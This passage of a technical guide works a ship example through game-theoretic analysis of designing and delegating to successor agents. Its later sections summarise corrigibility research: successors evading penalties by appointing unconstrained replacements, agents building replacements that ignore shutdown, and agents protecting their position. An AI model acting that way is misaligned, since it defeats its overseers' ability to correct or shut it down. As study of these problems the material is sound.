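*PyCID*, an open-source Python library from the Causal Incentives project, implements these methods. To enter the ship example, a user lists the nine edges, assigns each decision and utility node to an agent, and supplies the options, probabilities and payoffs. The library can then draw the diagram and its relevance graph, list the subgames and find equilibria.

According to Fox, PyCID finds every subgame perfect equilibrium in which no agent randomises, in any MAID, whereas Koller and Milch's algorithm finds only one equilibrium. For the ship, PyCID should return 16 solutions, which differ only where there is no successor. In all 16, the designer builds the penalised successor.

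The library still works as a reference implementation, but its development appears to have stopped. Gitpedia's *PyCID* page, updated in May 2026, lists version 0.8.2, from September 2023, as the latest release. Code written for earlier versions may need changes. Version 0.8 removed the separate functions for finding equilibria in which no agent randomises, so users now call `get_spe` with the "enumpure" solver to find the subgame perfect ones. Since version 0.7, names in a payoff formula must match the node names' capitalisation. The examples printed in Fox's thesis use lower-case names for capitalised nodes, so readers who copy them will probably need to change the names first.

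## When the game has several solutions, or none of the simple kind

Working backwards produced a single solution in the ship example because one option was clearly better in each of the successor's comparisons, and the successor's best rule did not depend on the designer's. Small changes to the example remove one or both of these features. The game may then have several equilibria worth very different amounts to the designer, or only an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If an agent has to decide without remembering its own earlier decisions, the game may have no equilibrium in ordinary policies.

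### A successor that is indifferent in storms

Suppose a new design joins the menu, a storm-indifferent successor. It costs nothing to build. In calm weather it values sailing at 10 and waiting at 6, but in a storm it values both at 6. If it waits in a storm with probability $p$, it is worth

$$0.7\times 10+0.3\,[4p-20(1-p)]=1+7.2p$$

to the designer. The penalised successor is worth 7.2, so the new design is better only if $p$ is above 6.2/7.2, or about 0.86. The successor's payoffs do not determine $p$, because every value of $p$ is a best response. Backward induction therefore produces a different subgame perfect equilibrium for each value. A tie like this is easy to spot, since two entries in the successor's row of the payoff table are equal.

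Researchers have written extensively about ties in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it before responding. Here the designer is the leader and the successor is the follower. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so $p$ is 1 and the designer builds the storm-indifferent successor, which is worth 8.2. In a weak one, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so $p$ is 0, the storm-indifferent successor is worth only 1, and the designer builds the penalised successor, which is worth 7.2.

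The strong version is standard, though it is less cautious. According to *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018), the main reason is that a weak equilibrium may not exist. In the ship example, suppose the designer can choose the size $f$ of the device's fine, and the device costs $f/5$, so the usual fine of 5 still costs 1. The successor waits in storms if the fine is above 4, which makes the design worth $8.2-f/5$. This value rises towards 7.4 as the designer lowers the fine towards 4. But at exactly 4 the successor is indifferent, and if it then sails, the value drops to 7 − 3 − 0.8 = 3.2. For every fine above 4 there is a slightly smaller one that is better, so no fine is best. If the successor breaks ties in the designer's favour, the designer chooses 4 and gets 7.4.

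Favourable ties are usually defended on the grounds that the leader can break them itself while losing almost nothing, as the same example shows. A fine of 4.1 gives the successor a definite reason to wait and is worth 7.38. A designer that can freely adjust a successor's payoffs should break ties this way instead of relying on luck, and a very small fine would be enough for the storm-indifferent successor.

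This defence fails if the leader cannot make the adjustment it needs. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a guard can protect four targets only in fixed combinations. The defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3, but any small change to the guard's schedule makes the attacker prefer a target that is worse for the defender. With small changes the defender can secure at best a payoff close to −2/3, while a quite different schedule would secure almost −1/2. A defender who relies on the strong equilibrium therefore overestimates the payoff and chooses the wrong schedule. Similarly, if the ship's designer has to take the storm-indifferent successor as it is, the designer cannot break the tie. Randomising between designs would not help, because the successor sees which design it has. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, also warns that the existence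 of an equilibrium in which ties break in the leader's favour does not justify assuming that they will.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that, for almost all follower payoffs, the follower has exactly one best response to each choice the leader can make without randomising. Exact ties can still matter, because a successor's payoffs are not drawn at random. An objective will produce many ties if it ignores the weather's effect on some outcome, or if it grades outcomes only as acceptable or unacceptable. A designer that looks for the smallest fine that works will also produce many ties.

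Near-ties also matter if the successor is slightly unreliable. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) handles both ties and near-ties in general Stackelberg games. The leader assumes that the follower may pick any option whose payoff is within some margin $\delta$ of the best, and that it will pick the one that is worst for the leader. In the original menu, a penalised successor prefers waiting in a storm by only 1, so if $\delta$ is between 1 and 4, the designer has to allow for it sailing in a storm, and the design is worth 3. A full-objective successor prefers waiting in a storm by 24 and sailing in calm weather by 4, so it is still worth 6.2 and becomes the best choice. If $\delta$ is above 4, even this successor might wait in calm weather. Its value then falls to 4.2 + 1.2 − 2 = 3.4, and the designer should build nothing and keep the ship in harbour for 5.4.

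### A device that the successor cannot see

If the designer has an output-only successor and can secretly fit it with the usual device, the relevance graph has a cycle, as shown earlier.

The game has no equilibrium without randomisation. If the successor always waits in storms, the designer saves money by leaving the device out. But if the device is never there, the successor always sails in storms. The designer then installs the device, because it reduces the damage by more than it costs. Once the device is always there, the successor goes back to waiting, and the cycle repeats.

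Let $h$ be the probability that the designer installs the device and $q$ the probability that the successor sails in a storm. In calm weather it always sails. The successor is willing to randomise only at the break-even point found earlier, where $10-5h=6$, so $h=0.8$.

The designer is willing to randomise only if the device makes no difference to its expected payoff. With the device it gets $7.2-4.2q$ and without it $8.2-7.2q$, so

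$$7.2-4.2q=8.2-7.2q,\qquad\text{so } q=\tfrac13.$$

In the only equilibrium, the designer installs the device with probability 0.8 and the successor sails in a third of storms. The designer's expected payoff is 5.8, which is 1.4 less than the 7.2 it would get if the device were visible. The successor's expected payoff is 8.8 in both cases.

Each agent's probability depends on the other's payoffs, so doubling the hidden fine to 10 only lets the designer install the device less often. $h$ falls to 0.4, but the successor still sails in a third of storms and the designer still gets 5.8. Lowering the device's cost to 0.5 reduces $q$ to 1/6 and raises the designer's payoff to 7.

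The simplest remedy is to let the successor see the device. If that is impossible and the full menu is available, the designer should build a full-objective successor, which yields 6.2 rather than 5.8.

Another remedy is for the designer to commit publicly to a probability $h$ of installing the device but keep the result secret, as a tax office might announce how many returns it audits but not which ones. If the designer commits to $h=0.81$, the successor waits in storms. The designer gets 8.2 − 0.81 = 7.39, which is more than with a visible device because the designer sometimes avoids the cost of installing it. As $h$ approaches 0.8, the value approaches 7.4, the same as with an adjustable fine, because a fine of 5 with probability 0.8 averages 4.

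At exactly 0.8, however, the successor is indifferent. If it waits, the designer gets 7.4, and if it sails, the designer gets 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Bulinski and colleagues show that this is the normal situation. For almost all payoffs, the leader has a unique best commitment, which is either a definite choice that ties do not affect or a randomised one at which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. This is consistent with an older theorem of von Stengel and Zamir, which says that the highest payoff a leader can get with favourable ties almost always equals the highest it can approach with adverse ones. The ship's designer can get as close to 7.4 as it likes by staying slightly above 0.8, however the successor breaks ties. But Bulinski and colleagues add that a leader very close to the tie is vulnerable to a follower that makes small mistakes.

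*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that commitment requires that the leader cannot go back on it and that the follower sees it before acting. Both requirements are hard to meet here. Once the successor expects the designer to install the device with probability 0.81, and so waits in storms, the designer would gain by never installing it.

A successor that infers the probability from past ships may also get it wrong. Suppose the designer keeps to 0.81, and the successor estimates the probability as the share of three earlier ships that had the device. It waits only if all three had one, which happens with probability 0.81³, or about 0.53. It therefore sails in about 47 per cent of storms, and the designer gets roughly 5.2, less than in the equilibrium without commitment. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives an example in which commitment loses its whole advantage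 when the follower has only a limited number of observations.

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) covers the case where the follower can distinguish some of the leader's actions but not others. Hiding a little more can make the leader much worse off, but in simulations a small amount of observability provided most of the benefit of full observability. This is a reason to show the successor at least part of its design.

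### Two agents with the same goal

Hidden choices can cause trouble even if the designer and the successor want the same thing. Suppose the designer has to set up the harbour's equipment for one of two signal codes, and the successor has to choose a code for the ship without knowing which code the designer chose. Each gets 10 if both choose the first code, 4 if both choose the second, and 0 if the codes differ.

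The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, both agents choose the first code. In another, both choose the second, because an agent that switched alone would get 0 instead of 4. In the third, each agent chooses the first code with probability 2/7 and expects a payoff of only 20/7, or about 2.9. The signs of this problem are a cycle in the relevance graph and two equilibria that both agents rank the same way.

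A single agent that planned both choices would never choose the second code, since it could change both at once and get 10. But drawing the pair as one agent helps only if that agent plans its decisions together. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe an agent that has forgotten its first choice when it makes its second. If, at each decision, it treats its behaviour at the other as fixed, it can get stuck on the worse option, just as two agents can. They also note that the loss has no upper limit, because raising the payoff of the better option from 10 to a million would leave the worse equilibrium in place.

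The connection works in both directions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a game played by a team with a common goal can be treated as a decision problem for one forgetful agent. The best joint plan is then well defined, and the remaining task is to get the team to follow it.

For the ship, the easiest solution is to add an information edge from the designer's code to the successor's choice. The successor then matches the code it sees, the designer chooses the first code, and backward induction gives 10 as the only subgame perfect result. The designer could also build the first code into the successor and leave it no choice.

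### When small mistakes rule out an equilibrium

Trembling-hand perfection, the test based on occasional mistakes, might remove bad equilibria like these. Hammond and colleagues define it for MAIDs using restricted versions of the game, in which every option in every situation has a small minimum probability, so that agents occasionally choose it by mistake. A policy profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if some sequence of Nash equilibria of these restricted games approaches it as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

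The test does not remove the second signal code. If the other agent chooses the first code by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, an agent expects $4(1-\varepsilon)$ from the second code and $10\varepsilon$ from the first. The second code is better as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 2/7, so both agents keep using it when mistakes are rare.

The test also does not determine what a storm-indifferent successor will do. Mistakes by the designer would change how often such a successor exists, but once it exists and sees a storm, it gets 6 whether it sails or waits, so every value of $p$ passes the test.

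The result changes if the second code is useless, so that both agents get 0 unless both choose the first. Both choosing the second is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by switching alone. But if the other agent has any chance $\varepsilon > 0$ of choosing the first code by mistake, choosing the first gives an expected payoff of $10\varepsilon$ and choosing the second gives 0, so only the equilibrium with the first code remains.

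The difference is weak domination. One policy weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. In a game with two players who make one decision each, trembling-hand perfection removes every weakly dominated policy. A useless code is weakly dominated, but a code worth 4 is not, because it is the best response to itself. If sailing and waiting always give the same payoff, neither dominates the other.

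Removing an equilibrium in this way does not always make the agents better off. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two governments' security agencies each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to attack, and also for neither to attack. But being attacked without attacking back is especially harmful, so an agency that fears the other might attack by mistake should attack. In the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, both attack and both suffer damage.

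### Identical successors that cannot tell which post they hold

A designer may build several copies of the same successor. Suppose a ship's route has two junctions, with a copy in charge at each. Each copy can turn off or continue, but it cannot tell which junction it is at. Turning off at the first junction is worth 0 to everyone, turning off at the second is worth 4, and never turning off is worth 1.

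These are the payoffs of the absent-minded driver, Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 puzzle about a motorist who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) show how to draw it as a MAID.

If the modeller gives each successor its own decision rule, the solution looks easy. The first successor continues, the second turns off, and the designer gets 4. But the two copies run the same program on the same observations, so they cannot follow different rules. If both continue with probability $x$, the expected payoff is

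$$4x(1-x)+x^2=4x-3x^2,$$

which is highest at $x=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A designer that treats the copies as independent agents therefore expects three times what it can actually get.

The copies can get a payoff above 1 only if each tosses its own coin, so that they sometimes act differently. If the shared rule is always to turn off, the payoff is 0, and if it is always to continue, the payoff is 1. A coin tossed once for both copies does no better than 1, because it only chooses between these two rules.

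Fox and colleagues add arrows from the extra node that holds the decision rule to both decisions. Each arrow stands for a separate draw from the same probabilities. They call an agent absent-minded if one of its rules has more than one such arrow, and forgetful if it has separate rules but no longer knows an earlier choice or observation. The arrows between the ordinary nodes do not show which of the two applies. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible observations, so a designer that plans to use copies should look for pairs that meet this condition.

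The remedy is to give the copies a way to be told apart, such as a number on each post that the successor there can read. The designer can then tell number 1 to continue and number 2 to turn off, which achieves the payoff of 4. Numbering the posts raises the payoff by up to 4 − 4/3, or about 2.7. Without numbers, the designer can still choose the best shared rule in advance, but how a copy should reason about the others once it is at its post is a separate question.

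### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Every example so far had an equilibrium, even if it was an unattractive one. Fox and colleagues show that a game with a forgetful agent can have none, at least if the agent randomises separately at each decision. They call such policies behavioural, and all the policies in the earlier sections were of this kind.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. Alice chooses heads or tails. Bob submits a choice in advance and has to confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten it. If his two choices agree, he wins 1 from Alice when his choice differs from hers and loses 1 when it matches. If his two choices disagree, he loses 1 whatever she chooses.

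In an equilibrium, Alice has to randomise, because Bob would exploit a predictable choice and she would then want to change it. She is willing to randomise only if Bob is as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that he chooses heads the first and second time. Then

$$ab=(1-a)(1-b),\qquad\text{so } a+b=1.$$

The probability that Bob's choices disagree is therefore $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which is at least one half. His wins and losses from the remaining games cancel, so his expected payoff is at most −1/2. But he could get at least 0 by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, whichever does better against Alice, so he is not playing a best response. Hence no behavioural equilibrium exists.

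The usual proof that equilibria exist requires a blend of two best responses to be a best response too. If Alice tosses a fair coin, "always heads" and "always tails" are both best responses for Bob and give him 0. But blending them by tossing a coin at each decision is not a best response, because his choices then disagree half the time, which never happens under either policy. The requirement fails for the same reason in a second version, where Bob is absent-minded.

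Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on how the modeller divides the decisions among agents. Suppose two successors replace Bob, each making one of his decisions and receiving his payoffs, and they cannot communicate. If all three players toss fair coins, none of them can gain by changing its own choice, so this is an equilibrium. It gives each successor −1/2, although the pair could get 0 by coordinating. Modelling the decisions separately therefore restores an equilibrium, but that equilibrium doesn't show that a better joint plan exists.

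### What mixed and correlated policies repair

Bob can solve this problem by tossing one coin at the start and using the result for both decisions. This is a mixed policy, meaning one that makes a single random choice among complete deterministic policies. If Bob chooses "heads twice" or "tails twice" with equal probability and Alice tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by changing policy, and Bob gets 0. Fox and colleagues use Nash's original theorem to show that every MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies. In a diagram, the coin is a new node with an information edge to each of the agent's decisions.

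A designer could provide such a coin by giving two successors the same random number before they leave harbour. But if the agent is supposed to have no memory, assuming a shared coin contradicts that premise. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) points out that coordinating choices in different situations implicitly requires memory, so it treats behavioural policies as the natural choice. Tewolde and colleagues do the same.

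Mixed policies can also require many more probabilities than behavioural ones. For the ship's successor, a behavioural policy needs ten, one for each situation, while a mixed policy needs 1,023. Mixed policies can also be worse for absent-minded agents, which in the junction example get at most 1 from a mixed policy but up to 4/3 from a behavioural one. If an agent is forgetful but not absent-minded, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any behavioural policy against given opponents. Fox and colleagues also allow behavioural mixtures, in which an agent randomises both at the start and at each decision.

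Subgame perfect equilibria follow the same pattern. In an online discussion, a developer of the theory said that every MAID has one if agents can use mixed policies, but may not if agents are restricted to behavioural policies and lack sufficient recall.

Correlated policies extend the shared coin to several agents. A mediator draws a complete policy profile from a known distribution and tells each agent its own policy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also a correlated equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium always exists.

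A mediator cannot help with the hidden device. Only one distribution meets the conditions for obedience. In it, the designer installs the device with probability 0.8 and the successor independently plans to sail in a third of storms, so the designer still gets 5.8. In the signal-code game, a mediator that always recommends the first code solves the problem, but one that always recommends the second would also be obeyed.

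The timing of the recommendations can matter. Fox and colleagues give a hiring example in which Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and can send Bob one of two free signals. Bob gets 10 for hiring her if she is hard-working, 0 for hiring her if she is lazy and 6 for rejecting her. Alice gets 4 from the job if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium, Bob rejects Alice, so she gets 0 and he gets 6.

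Suppose the mediator waits until Alice knows her type. It picks one of the signals at random as a password and tells her only if she is hard-working. A lazy Alice guesses correctly half the time, so an applicant with the right password is hard-working with probability 2/3. Bob expects 20/3 from hiring that applicant, which is more than the 6 he gets by not hiring. Alice's expected payoff rises to 3.5 and Bob's to 6.5. Fox and colleagues call this kind of solution a MAID correlated equilibrium.

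### How hard the calculations are

The ship is small enough to solve by hand, but the general problems are hard even for computers. Fox and colleagues classify three of them:

| Question | Difficulty in general | When it becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff against the others' fixed policies? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete if the graph is close to a tree |
| Is a given behavioural policy profile a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete if the graph is close to a tree |
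| Does a behavioural Nash equilibrium exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | always yes with sufficient recall |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer once it has the right evidence, and in coNP if it can do so for a "no" answer. The superscript PP means that even this check may require a hard probability calculation, because computing an expected utility in a large Bayesian network can be slow. NEXPTIME-hard problems are harder still, and even checking the evidence can take exponentially long. Treewidth measures how close a diagram is to a tree, and the easier cases in the first two rows require it to stay below a fixed limit as the diagram grows.

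Finding an equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. But a computer can find an equilibrium without randomisation in polynomial time if the relevance graph has no cycles, each decision has a limited number of parents and best responses are quick to calculate. It can also find a MAID correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the agents have sufficient recall and the treewidth is limited.

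Game trees have similar problems. Tewolde and colleagues prove that when agents forget, it is hard to distinguish games that have a Nash equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one. This holds even for two players with directly opposed interests who are never absent-minded. The complexity class they find, $\Sigma_2^P$, is lower than NEXPTIME, but the two results are not directly comparable because complexity is measured relative to input size, and a MAID can be much smaller than its tree.

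## Choosing the successor's objective, information and options

The designer can measure what each part of a design is worth by changing the successor's objective, information or options one at a time and solving the ship game again. It can then compare the result with its best options so far, which are worth 7.2 (the penalised successor), 6.2 (the full-objective successor) and 5.4 (building nothing and waiting). The general results below come from the literature on delegation and self-modification, and the ship calculations apply them. Unless stated otherwise, the successor knows its design and does what is best for itself.

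### The objective

The penalised successor is worth 1 more than the full-objective one, although its goals are further from the designer's, because it acts the same way and costs 1 less. A closer match is therefore worth paying for only if it changes what the successor does. For the ship, an objective $S$ is good enough if

$$S(\text{calm},\text{sail})>S(\text{calm},\text{wait})\quad\text{and}\quad S(\text{storm},\text{wait})>S(\text{storm},\text{sail}).$$

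The designer should build the cheapest successor that meets both conditions.

Economists have found similar cases in which a difference in goals does no harm. In *Waiting for Fake News* (2023), a principal lets an intermediary with a small bias choose between a safe and a risky option. The principal never wants to overrule the intermediary, because whenever the intermediary picks the risky option, the principal prefers it too. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), a principal relies on a mediator to run an experiment. Delegation changes nothing if the principal's preferred experiment remains feasible and the mediator's own interests add the same amount to the value of every experiment. In the ship example, a weaker condition is enough. A penalised successor is far from neutral about sailing, but it ranks the two acts correctly in both kinds of weather.

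This reasoning assumes the designer has listed every situation that matters. Suppose that with probability $g$ the harbour mouth is full of ice, that sailing into ice is as bad for the designer as sailing into a storm without the device, and that the device does not respond to ice. If there is ice, a penalised successor would sail, giving the designer −20, while a full-objective successor would wait, giving the designer 4. The full-objective successor is then worth its extra cost of 1 if $24g$ is more than 1, so a 5 per cent chance of ice is enough to reverse the choice.

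### What the successor can see

If the penalised successor cannot see the weather, it has to choose one act for both kinds. It expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 from sailing and 6 from waiting, so it always sails, and the designer's value falls from 7.2 to 7 − 3 − 1 = 3. A larger fine does not solve the problem, because a fine above about 13.3 makes the successor wait in all weather, which earns only 5.4 before the cost of the device.

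A forecast that is usually right can still leave the successor's behaviour unchanged. If the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time in either kind of weather, the probability of a storm after a storm warning is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Sailing is then worth about 6.03 to the penalised successor, slightly more than waiting, so it ignores the warning and the designer still gets 3. With a forecast that is right 91 per cent of the time, the successor waits after a warning and the design is worth 6.57. Raising the fine from 5 to 5.1 would also make the successor wait after a warning from the 90 per cent forecast. The designer therefore has to consider the quality of the successor's information when setting the fine.

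More information can also make a successor worse for the designer. Suppose a successor costs nothing and seeks storms because it hopes to salvage wrecks. It values sailing at 10 in a storm and 3 in calm weather, and waiting at 6. If it cannot see the weather, it expects 5.1 from sailing, so it waits and the designer gets 5.4. If it can see the weather, it sails only in storms and the designer gets 4.2 − 6 = −1.8.

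*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) finds that a principal's payoff from delegating can fall in this way when the agent becomes better informed. But in that model, better information never hurts a principal who chooses optimally whether to delegate. The loss arises only when the principal was indifferent between delegating and acting directly. The storm-seeking successor fits this result because, without information, it gives the designer a payoff of 5.4, the same as the designer could get alone.

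The guarantee does not cover every kind of information. Suppose that in one storm in five the price of the cargo jumps, which adds 2 to a penalised successor's payoff from sailing and nothing to the designer's. A successor that sees the price will sail in those storms, because its payoff is 7 from sailing and 6 from waiting. This lowers the designer's payoff by 14 on 6 per cent of voyages, so the design is worth 6.36. A successor that sees only the weather expects 5.4 from sailing in a storm, so it waits, and the design is worth 7.2 again. The designer should therefore let its successor see the weather but not the price.

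Withholding information may have the opposite effect on a successor that is supposed to defer to someone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues about an assistant that can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a human who may switch it off. Giving the assistant less information, or the human more, can make the assistant less inclined to wait, because the human can learn something from its decision to wait.

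### What the successor may do

Forbidding the successor to sail gives the designer 5.4 before building costs, which is no better than building nothing. The ban prevents storm losses, but it also makes the successor's view of the weather useless.

The economist Bengt Holmström raised the general question in 1977: *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) puts it as how much discretion to give a decision-maker who is better informed but may be biased. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently and can only limit its choices. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) writes the problem as

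$$\max_{D\subseteq Y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_P(y^*(\theta),\theta)\big],\qquad y^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{y\in D}u_A(y,\theta),$$

where $Y$ contains all possible acts, $D$ the permitted ones and $\theta$ what the agent knows. The principal picks $D$, and the agent then picks its favourite act in $D$. Active systems theory, a parallel tradition, judges a menu by the result it guarantees instead of the average. A designer that did this would build nothing, because waiting without a successor guarantees it 4 and the penalised successor only 3.

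*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes work on a variant of Holmström's problem in which the principal adds costs to some options instead of forbidding them. The fine is an example. It helps on the ship because the device can distinguish a storm from calm weather. A ban on sailing in storms would work equally well, but something other than the successor's goodwill would have to enforce it.

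With more than two acts, the designer can permit a range. Suppose the successor chooses a speed between 0 and 1. The best speed for the designer, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the successor, which sees $\theta$, would like to go faster by $b$. The designer loses the square of the difference between the actual speed and $\theta$. If it sets a speed limit $c$, its expected loss is

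$$b^2(c-b)+\tfrac13\big[b^3+(1-c)^3\big]$$

as long as $c$ is at least $b$. The first term comes from days when the successor gets the speed it wants, and the second from days when the limit binds. The loss is smallest at $c=1-b$, for any $b$ up to one half. With $b=0.2$, full discretion costs the designer about 0.035, a limit of 0.8 costs about 0.029, and a fixed speed of 0.5 costs about 0.083. A more biased successor should get a lower limit, and at $b=0.5$ the limit removes all discretion. Even without a limit, though, full discretion beats a fixed speed as long as $b$ is below about 0.33.

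A range of this kind is not always the best menu. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives conditions under which it is. In some cases, the range contains only a single act. In the model of *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal does best by drawing the menu at random. Each menu needs only a default act and one range above it, with a gap between them.

No fixed menu helps with a successor whose preferences don't depend on what it knows. An output-only successor picks sailing from any menu that includes it. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) shows that a random veto can still extract such an agent's information. In its example, a policy maker chooses between a mild policy, an aggressive policy and the status quo. One of the two new policies is suitable, with equal probability, and only an adviser knows which. The policy maker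 gets 1 from the suitable policy, −3 from the other and 0 from the status quo. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo, whichever is suitable. If the policy maker always accepts a mild proposal and vetoes an aggressive one half the time, the adviser expects 1 from either proposal, so it may as well recommend the suitable policy. If it does, the policy maker expects 0.75 instead of 0.

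This requires a third possible act, going into dock, which an output-only successor values at 0 and the designer at 5. The successor may wait or ask to sail. If it asks, the ship sails with probability 0.6 and otherwise goes into dock. Both choices are worth 6 to the successor. If it asks to sail only in calm weather, the designer gets 0.7 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, whereas fixed menus give at most 5.4.

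But the designer cannot make this tie safe by adjusting the odds, as it could by adjusting a fine. At 0.61, the successor asks to sail in all weather, which is worth about 2.6 to the designer, and at 0.59 it always waits. The designer must also commit to the veto in advance, because a successor that asks to sail only in calm weather reveals that the weather is calm, and the designer would then rather let it sail. Hu and Lei report that researchers disagree about ordinary vetoes, where the principal decides after hearing the proposal. Dessein found in 2002 that full discretion is better than a veto unless the two sides' interests differ greatly, while Marino reached the opposite conclusion in 2007 under different assumptions.

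A designer may also want to remove options so that the successor will look for information. Suppose a full-objective successor must make an effort to learn the weather. It can also anchor outside the harbour, which is worth 8 in calm weather and 3 in a storm to both agents. Without checking the weather, its best act is to anchor, which averages 6.5. Checking raises the average to 8.2, a gain of 1.7. If the designer forbids anchoring, the best act without checking is to wait, which averages 5.4, and checking adds 2.8. A successor that counts the effort as a loss of 2 will therefore check only if anchoring is forbidden. If the designer does not count that effort as its own loss, the ban raises the design's value from 4.5 to 6.2.

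Szalay showed in 2005 that removing intermediate acts can give the agent a reason to inform itself, even when the two sides want the same acts. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) notes that removing acts may also lower the principal's payoff. On the ship, this happens if checking costs 3, because the successor does not check even under the ban, and the designer gets 3.4 instead of 4.5. In the model of *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), leaving the menu unrestricted is always among the best solutions, because any act the principal removed would sometimes have been the right one.

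Wide discretion can also fail if the successor worries about being replaced. In *Constraining to Motivate* (2021), an agent with full discretion may protect its position by learning nothing and choosing an act that looks moderate and safe. For some costs of information, an agent without that worry would have gathered information and acted on it.

### A successor that appoints its own successor

So far the successor could only sail or wait. Suppose it can also hand the ship over, free of charge, to a new output-only successor without a device, and that only the agent that sails is fined. The diagram then needs a handover decision for the successor and a sailing decision for its replacement.

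Backward induction starts with the replacement, which sails in all weather. In a storm, the penalised successor gets 5 from sailing, 6 from waiting and 10 from handing over, so it hands over. In calm weather it gets 10 whether it sails or hands over. Its expected payoff rises from 8.8 to 10, while the designer's falls from 7.2 to 7 − 6 − 1 = 0, because the replacement has no device to limit storm damage. A full-objective successor would never hand over in a storm, since it values sailing in a storm at −20 whoever does it. It is still worth 6.2 to the designer and is now the designer's best choice.

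A larger fine would not help. Even if the successor were fined 1,000 for sailing in a storm, it could still get 10 by handing over to a successor of its own. The fine has to affect the choice of that second successor.

One way to achieve this is to make the device pass to every replacement. The replacement then waits in storms, so the first successor gains nothing by handing over, and the design is worth 7.2 again. Every later replacement must inherit the device too. If only the first one does, it can hand over to another successor without the device, and the ship sails in storms. Alternatively, the successor could pay the fine if its replacement sails in a storm. Handing over would then be worth 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 it gets by waiting. American agency law takes this second approach. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal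 for the subagent's conduct.

The designer could also fine the successor for handing over. In a storm the successor gains 4 by handing over, so any fine above 4 would stop it. But it might then find another way to get the ship to sea. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives this as a general reason to distrust penalties, because an agent that still wants the forbidden result has a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition misses. A full-objective successor has no reason to search for them, which may justify its extra cost when the designer cannot list every way round a fine.

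Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. One of their requirements is that it should build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. They examine an agent with a normal objective $U_N$ and a shutdown objective $U_S$, which applies once someone presses a button. To stop the agent from caring whether anyone presses it, they add a correction to $U_S$ for each act $a$:

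$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

The expected value of $a$ is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]$ whether or not someone presses the button. If the agent builds machinery that ignores the button, $U_S$ falls, but $f$ rises to compensate. The agent would therefore not accept any loss of $U_N$ to make the machinery obey. Unlike the penalised successor, it gains nothing from the disobedience itself, but it will build a disobedient replacement whenever that is slightly more convenient.

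Later proposals try to make the property carry over to successors. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the shutdown behaviour is part of the agent's reward function. The agent has an incentive to protect that function, so it passes the behaviour on to its successors, provided that several conditions hold. Nayebi gives an agent five scores, for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task never outweighs the other four. Nayebi claims that if the learned scores and the planning are close to correct, the probability of a safety violation has an upper limit, even when agents create other agents. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the safety requirements.

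### Delegation through an intermediary

A designer can also limit which replacements the successor may appoint. The ship's designer gets 7.2 if it permits only penalised replacements. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a general problem with this structure, in which a principal deals with an agent only through a delegate. The delegate offers the agent a menu of contracts, and the principal controls only which menus the delegate may offer.

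Thereze and Vaidya's main theorem compares this with a principal who can talk to both parties. That principal needs the agent to be willing to take part and report honestly given its beliefs about what the delegate knows. When the principal works through a delegate, the agent must be willing to take part and report honestly whatever the delegate knows, because the delegate's choice of menu may reveal it. They show that a principal who works through a delegate can achieve exactly the outcomes that meet this stricter condition, at least when neither party's information affects the other's preferences.

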